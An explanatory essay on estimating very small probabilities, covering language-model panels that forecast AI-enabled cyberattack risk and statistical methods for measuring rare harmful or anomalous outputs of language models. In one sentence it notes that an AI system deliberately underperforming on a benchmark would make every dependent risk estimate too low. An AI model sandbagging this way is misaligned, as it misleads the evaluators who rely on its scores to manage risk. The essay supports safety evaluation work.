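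Forecasters on a public site can score best on an extinction question by entering the lowest probability allowed, whatever they believe, because no points will be awarded if humanity goes extinct. The tournament tried to avoid this problem by rewarding people for predicting other participants' estimates. This gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. A language model that reproduces the superforecasters' 0.074% has matched a human estimate, and nobody knows whether that estimate is too high or too low.

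## Language model panels in cyber risk assessment

Some risk analysts now use language models in place of expert panels. A model estimates the chance of each step in a chain of events, and the analysts multiply these estimates to get the chance of the whole chain. The result can be a very small probability even if nobody asked the model to estimate one, and any errors in the estimates multiply too.

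### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method of this kind in December 2025. The team, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break the scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attempt must complete and the damage if it succeeds.
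3. Estimate each number for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and other data. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark whose tasks run from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, and sample from it repeatedly to get a range for the yearly loss.

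If an attack has to complete every step, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the chances for each route.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the method to build nine risk models, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. One model covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies. These are its approximate baseline probabilities for the steps that the experts later reconsidered:

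| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Move through the network | 65% |
| Encrypt the victim's systems | 80% |
| Get paid | 30% |

The probabilities multiply to about 3.3%, or one in 31. In the baseline, about ten such gangs each make about 200 attempts per year, so roughly 65 of the 2,000 attempts would end in a ransom payment. The smallest probability in the table is 30%, which is 300 times one in a thousand.

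Experts also give a lowest and highest plausible value for each number, and say how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A computer turns each answer into a probability distribution. It then picks one expert at random, draws every number from that expert's distributions, calculates the yearly loss and repeats the process. Using one expert at a time avoids mixing a pessimist's high estimates with an optimist's low ones.

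### Nine experts and five personas

The human estimates came from a modified Delphi panel, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasoning and then revise their answers. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The process takes weeks or months, so the human panel covered only the ransomware model.

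For all nine models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They call this a simulated Delphi study, but they ran only one round because a second round hardly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. The two panels agreed much less on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones. If all three were 70% lower, the calculated loss would be 37 times lower. In the actual results, the panels' estimates of how much AI increases the total loss sometimes differed more than tenfold.

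The human and simulated experts raised many of the same points. The human experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because the main barrier is getting accepted by the criminal groups that supply the software. One of these groups used to demand a deposit of one bitcoin. The simulated experts also mentioned money, organisation and criminal contacts. But some human experts thought a very capable AI could raise the chance of breaking in to nearly 100%, while the simulated experts expected less improvement because the baseline was already 60%.

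The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. This might reflect real agreement or the fact that one model wrote all five sets of answers. The upper tail of the human panel's range for the total loss grew longer as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems. The simulated panel's range showed no clear pattern.

Narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. In two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the calculated loss fell when attackers got the best AI systems of the time. One reason was that the simulated experts expected the tools to cause attackers some trouble. The other was that they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more even one. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method calculates the mean as

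(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline range runs from 1 to 40 attackers, with 10 the most likely number, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. The calculated risk drops by about a quarter because the expert has left out the extremes.

Some answers also contradicted each other. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, although the prompt said the first AI could solve all the easier tasks too. Human experts saw all the task descriptions at once, which may have helped them stay consistent. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

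### Predicting known success rates

Nobody knows the chance that a ransomware gang will succeed with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. So in *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on quantities with known answers. Fritz had also worked on the cyber study.

Researchers used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed a model the other agents' results and descriptions of all the agents, and asked it for the missing rate. The model answered as five different experts, and they averaged the answers.

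| Model | Correlation with true rates | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91–0.97 | 4.5–5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.93–0.98 | 4.9–6.1 |
| GLM-5 | 0.94–0.97 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.92–0.98 | 4.0–5.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74–0.94 | 6.0–10.8 |

The panels did far better than guessing the average of the other agents' results, which would have been off by 12 to 20 points. They also made good use of the descriptions. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from −0.22 to 0.97 when the researchers revealed the names of the agents and the benchmark. A negative correlation is to be expected when the names are hidden, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores.

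Memorization of the scores doesn't seem to explain the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two leading models to recall the Cybench scores without showing them any other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large.

The lowest nonzero success rate in this test is 0.1%, for an agent that solved one or two of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. But like the tests of probability words, this test measures errors in percentage points, so it shows little about how well models estimate rates this low. Another benchmark, BountyBench, has four success rates of zero, but each comes from 40 tasks, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as about 7.5%.

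The panels' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. The true rate fell between the lowest and highest plausible values in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These figures don't measure calibration, because the researchers had not asked for a set level of confidence. But a risk model that treated such ranges as near-certain limits would often be wrong.

### Agreement with human panels

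Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, this time with two rounds and a model acting as mediator. In one, from March 2025, two human panels estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could develop a piece of malware, starting from a baseline of 25%. On average, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

The two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second one on average. If the second panel was right, GPT-5.1's close agreement with the first only means that it made a similar mistake. Experts and models may also make the same errors because they rely on the same sources, such as industry reports.

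They also repeated the ransomware study, where the simulated panels again came close to the human experts on probabilities but not on quantities. This table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI system in the study. The total is the product of the two medians.

| Panel | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
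| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The Claude Opus 4.1 panel's total is 19 times the GPT-5.1 panel's. Both panels gave similar reasons, such as law enforcement and the limited capacity of ransomware suppliers, so an analyst could not have told from the explanations which panel to believe.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator shared a summary of the panel's views, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model can therefore agree on an estimate that differs from another model's.

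Discussion can also lead a persona to abandon a correct answer. The instructions for the ransomware study gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The personas were meant to estimate the amount paid by those victims, but four of the five on each model started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. The risk model already includes the chance of payment as a separate step, so using $165,000 would count that chance twice and make the expected ransom about 3.3 times too low. One Claude persona started from the right figure and estimated $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower.

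The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000. Simulated panels have the advantage that they can easily be rerun after such a mistake, whereas a human panel can seldom meet again to fix one badly worded question. Repeating the whole ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes with each.

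The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres by 2050, compared with 120 for the human experts. Nobody will know for decades which estimate was closer. The most extreme estimates in the study were 5th and 95th percentiles, which correspond to one-in-20 chances.

### How errors multiply

The ransomware model's steps are all fairly likely, so moderate errors in their probabilities have a limited effect on the product. If all six probabilities were 6% too low, the product would be about 31% too low. Errors grow much faster when the steps are unlikely.

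Suppose an accident requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 3% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the accident is 0.03⁴, or about one in 1.2 million. If a model estimates 10% for each step, the combined estimate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, about 120 times too high. Each estimate is off by seven percentage points, not much more than the average error in the benchmark test. If the true chance of each step were 60% and the model estimated 67%, the combined estimate would be only 56% too high.

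The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. When an analyst multiplies four estimates that are each typically off by a factor of three, the errors partly cancel if they are too high as often as too low, and the product is typically off by a factor of about nine. If all four estimates are three times too high, the product is 81 times too high. Models tend to overestimate rare events, as they did in the simulated city, so an analyst can't assume the errors will cancel.

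Averaging several experts' totals doesn't solve this either, because the highest total largely determines the average. If one expert gives 3% for each of the four steps and another gives 10%, the average of their totals is about one in 20,000. That is 62 times the lower expert's total but half the higher expert's.

Breaking a risk into steps can still help. A model asked directly about the accident might estimate 1%, which is about 12,000 times too high, so an answer that is 120 times too high would be a great improvement. The steps are also much easier to check. A step with a 3% chance of failure would fail about 12 times in 400 trials, whereas the whole accident would occur about once in 1.2 million trials. If two experts disagree, their estimates for each step show where.

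But Murray and colleagues point out that a list of steps inevitably leaves out some ways an attack could succeed, which an expert might have considered when asked about the whole attack. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so their combined estimates may not describe any real attack. For simplicity, the researchers' network assumes no routes are missing. If the four-step accident could also happen in an unlisted way with a chance of one in 100,000, the true risk would be about 13 times the calculated one.

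### Steps that succeed together

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For four steps, the rule is

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Multiplying the success rates of the steps in an attack gives the chance that all of them succeed only if the steps are independent, and in practice they often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of companies have such poor security that each of four attack steps succeeds 90% of the time, while at all other companies each step succeeds about 2.1% of the time. Each step then has an overall success rate of 3%, and multiplying the four rates gives one in 1.2 million. The real chance that all four succeed at a randomly chosen company is about one in 150, or 8,100 times higher, because nearly all the risk comes from the badly protected 1%.

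The right probabilities to multiply are 3%, 28%, 85% and 90%, because an attacker who completes the first step has probably found a weak company, which makes the later steps much more likely to succeed. Ignoring this common cause makes the estimate of the overall risk too low, while overestimating each step makes it too high, so a model that does both could err in either direction.

Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. That is enough if an attacker can't reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But the expert must consider what earlier success implies about the target, and a model could easily fail to do this if it treats each step as a new question.

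More criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the calculation also leaves this out. If an AI system deliberately did badly on the benchmark, or the testers failed to bring out its full ability, every estimate that relied on the benchmark score would probably be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such a misleading score to outweigh every other number once analysts include it.

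### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A risk calculation can also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated result. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

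Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possible flaw alone contributes one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety study for a particle collider in New York, which put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The study's argument had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give it about a 0.3% chance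 of containing an error.

The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion. The size of the correction depends heavily on how likely the disaster is if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

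When a calculated risk is one in a billion, unknown errors could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can't be much lower because the estimate is already close to zero. For a calculated risk of 30%, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. The correction hardly matters for the ransomware model, because adding one in a million to a 3.3% chance of success barely changes it.

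The argument justifies treating all tiny risks alike only if the calculation is very unreliable. The table applies the formula to calculated risks of one in a thousand and one in a million. For simplicity, it uses the same number for the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw.

| Chance of a flaw, and of disaster if flawed | One in 1,000 becomes | One in a million becomes | Remaining ratio |
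|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | one in 1,000 | one in 500,000 | 500 |
| 1% | one in 920 | one in 9,900 | 11 |
| 10% | one in 92 | one in 100 | 1.1 |

Most of the thousandfold difference between the two risks remains if the calculation has been carefully checked, but almost none does if it is unreliable, and a model would then be right to give similar answers for both. A one-in-a-million forecast for a new kind of cyberattack probably belongs near the bottom of the table if it is based on a chain of guesses.

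Other small probabilities don't depend on a long argument. Lottery odds follow from the number of tickets, and millions of past draws have tested them. Ord and colleagues accept that people can correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million in such cases. Caution doesn't justify a model's never going below 1% for a one-in-a-million lottery ticket, because the model has good evidence for a number 10,000 times smaller.

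A cautious estimate of the total risk should also preserve the difference between two options. Suppose removing a safeguard raises the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the same possible flaw affects both calculations. In the last row of the table, the totals are 1.00% and 1.09%, so a model that rounded both to 1% would make the safeguard look useless. But the difference is about 0.09 percentage points, which is 90% of what it would be if the calculations were certainly sound and amounts to about 900 extra disasters over a million uses.

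Independent checks can reduce the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when both are flawed, the flaws add only one in a billion to the risk. Five personas on one model don't provide this independence. On the ransom question, for example, four of the five made the same mistake.

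Independence would matter a great deal if regulators set very low limits for AI risks. Murray and colleagues cite aviation as an example of what numerical risk models make possible, because American rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single calculation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed could show that a system meets such a limit only if the risk would still be below one in a million when the calculation is wrong.

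## Estimating a model's own rare failures

Researchers can estimate how often a language model will do something rare without asking any model for a number. They can run the model as many times as their budget allows and count how often the behaviour occurs. If they can see its token probabilities, they can also calculate the chance of any particular answer. By contrast, experts have to guess how likely a new kind of cyberattack is because they can't repeat the same conditions many times and count the attacks.

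The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. At a billion queries a day, even a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times a day.

Kaur's calculations showed that ordinary safety tests are too small to measure such rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a published test that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

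Seeing a rare failure once also takes far fewer runs than measuring how often it happens. If a failure has a one-in-10,000 chance, 30,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but estimating its rate to within 10% takes nearly four million. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same point about models that reproduce their training text.

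### Low probability estimation

The standard statement of the problem comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It has three ingredients: a distribution D that gives each possible input a probability, a model M, and a yes-or-no test C of the model's output. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs and counting.

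Wu and Hilton tried several methods on three very small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. Each model always gave its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The rare event was a model producing a particular token, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The methods were limited to 65,536 runs, too few to estimate the probabilities by counting how often the token appeared.

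### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails by sampling from an altered version that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer once in a million tries, and an altered version gives it 10% of the time. In 1,000 tries, the altered version gives the answer about 100 times. The answer is 100,000 times as likely in the altered version as in the original, so each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. The estimate is 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Direct sampling would need about a million tries to produce the answer once.

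In general, the estimate from n tries is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/r(x) over all failures x

where p(x) is the probability of the answer x in the original model and r(x) its probability in the altered one.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered version seldom produces some of the original's failures. Suppose the original also gives a second bad answer nine times in a million, which raises its true failure rate to ten in a million, but the altered version gives that answer only once in 100,000 tries. In 1,000 tries, there is a 99% chance that the second answer never appears, and the estimate is then ten times too low. If it appears once, that occurrence counts as 0.9 of a failure, and the estimate is about 90 times too high. The errors average out over many repetitions, but a researcher who runs the test once will probably get a figure that is far too low.

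*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to five openly available models with safety training, using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B chose its most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

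Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

The check doesn't extend to much smaller probabilities, because the direct estimates came from 10,000 samples per request. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, which are the requests where failures are rarest. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 samples can't confirm.

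### Extrapolation

Another approach is to measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Suppose a series of altered models each sits one step further from the original. The failure rate is 1% three steps away and 10% four steps away. If the rate keeps falling tenfold per step, the original fails once in 100,000 tries. If the measured fall from 10% had been eightfold instead, the estimate would have been one in 41,000, about 2.4 times as high. An error in the slope has a larger effect the further the trend is extrapolated, and the trend itself may change along the way.

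Reichherzer and colleagues need to check answers from only one altered version, because the token probabilities of its failures also show how fast the failure rate is changing. They tested the method on security flaws in code written by versions of the model Qwen3-8B. In each test, they used roughly 2,000 unchecked answers from a range of altered versions to choose one version, then checked about 1,000 new answers from it for flaws. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. A direct count at the lowest rates can take hundreds of thousands of checked answers.

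They also applied importance sampling to the same answers. The table shows five of their harder cases, in which the code could fail in several ways. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count. "Overlap" is the share of directly counted failures that also appeared among the altered version's failures.

| Direct count, per 100,000 | Overlap | Extrapolation: ratio to count | Importance sampling: ratio to count |
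|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling was up to 77 times too low or 11 times too high when there was little overlap, much as in the example with two bad answers. It was more accurate than extrapolation when overlap was high. But an analyst can't use the overlap to choose a method, because measuring it requires the direct count, which takes a lot of compute. However, a large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning that one of them is wrong.

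Wu and Hilton instead extrapolate from a model's internal activity. Their best method of this type splits the activity recorded on each input into two parts, then combines parts from different inputs as if the two parts were independent. In principle, 65,536 recordings give 4.3 billion combinations, enough to produce some very rare outputs. The method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

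They remain interested in it because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible. For example, if a model computed a secure hash, a function that nobody can practically reverse, no search would find an input with a given output. But we could easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples and is more efficient than sampling, but it works on simple networks with random weights, not trained language models.

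### Reaching a rare event in steps

A rare event can also be treated as the last step in a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

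For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts and found that 10% led to answers of at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to those prompts and kept a change only if the answer was still that long. Of the resulting prompts, 10% led to at least 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the level to 8,118 tokens, and in the last round 33.5% of prompts reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is

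0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 answers, and the same number of direct samples would have contained only about one such event. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In four comparisons on other models, the averages of five runs agreed with direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

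Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied much rarer outputs, using a harmless example. They asked how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours less readable text. They ran it with several strengths of this preference and combined the results, correcting for the preference as in importance sampling.

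This method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, but gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer. A lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* puts some of them at one in a hundred trillion. No direct count can confirm that figure, so as a partial check, Dorman and colleagues compared the results with those from the first half of each run. Some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their own size, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude, which would still be enough to tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

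### From a small test to deployment

A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tried yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment will be. The researchers measure the chance that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and then track how the highest of these chances grows with the number of prompts.

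If p is the chance of failure for the riskiest prompt, the forecast assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | one in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | one in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | one in 55 |
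| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | one in 7 |

Every prompt in the test looks safe, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one on which the model fails about one time in seven. The assumption behind the forecast comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, and holds for many, but not all, kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so a few unusual prompts can greatly change the forecast.

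They tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. A forecast within a factor of ten is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts.

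Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities, although a model could convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled up to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but 500 samples are too few to measure a one-in-a-million chance.

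The largest deployments in these tests were about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, while real services handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, but in practice, people who want a harmful answer will change their prompts when the first ones fail.

### Scoring estimates across many orders of magnitude

To compare these methods, researchers need a score that heavily penalizes a thousandfold error, however small the true probability is. The table shows the penalties under five scores when the true probability is one in a million. Penalties are comparable only within a row.

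| Score | Estimate: one in a thousand | Estimate: one in a billion | Estimate: zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Excess bits | 0.0014 | 0.0000085 | Infinite |
| Squared error of base-10 logarithms | 9 | 9 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 5.9 | 992 | Infinite |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 59 | 59 | About 1,070 |

Squared error and excess bits barely penalize an estimate that is 1,000 times too low. Comparing logarithms fixes this, but the resulting score is not proper. Suppose a researcher thinks the probability of an event is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The researcher's overall probability for the event is then about one in 2,000, but reporting one in a million gives the best expected score.

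Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, q/f − ln(q/f) − 1, where q is the true probability and f the estimate. It is proper and depends only on q/f, but it penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates and is infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

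Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose the shifted-power score in the last row:

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = f

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front gives the same ratio error about the same penalty at every level of rarity. The user chooses α according to whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. An α of 1.5 penalizes them about equally when they are off by the same factor, and higher values penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

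Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's experiment with a new method that searches a model's internal activity in steps. With α at 1.5, the new method beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, and this score penalizes low estimates much more than high ones.

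The recombination method overestimates the probabilities of the rarest outputs the most, so it understates the differences between risks. A team looking for possible catastrophes might accept estimates that are too high, but a team that wants to know whether a safeguard has cut a failure rate a thousandfold would find the less biased method more useful, even though its errors vary more from one output to another.

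The true probabilities in this experiment are uncertain. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four occurrences, which gives a standard error of about 48%. All the results come from models with at most four layers, and each failure was a single output token, so the results may not carry over to large models that write whole answers.

### Which inputs, and what counts as a failure

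A model's failure rate depends on what people ask it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) filled in problem templates with different values and found that a small share of the values caused a large share of the failures. A model that always fails on one input in a thousand has an average failure rate of 0.1%, but a user who keeps sending that input will see it fail every time.

Estimates can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated their random prompts with a small language model, and replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The estimated chance of an extremely long answer from one Nvidia model was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. The researchers warn against treating such figures as rates in actual use.

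Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. Direct sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer tries. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

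Estimated failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* compares narrower and broader definitions on 9,000 answers per model. The broader definitions also count gibberish and answers that should have been refusals. The ratio between different models' failure rates changes with the definition.

Even with a fixed definition of failure, researchers often rely on another language model to judge whether each answer meets it. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A model that fails once in a million tries will then appear to fail about once in 10,000, and about 99% of the flagged answers will be harmless. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer, whether or not the flag is correct. Measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate would require a judge with a false-alarm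 rate well below one in a million.
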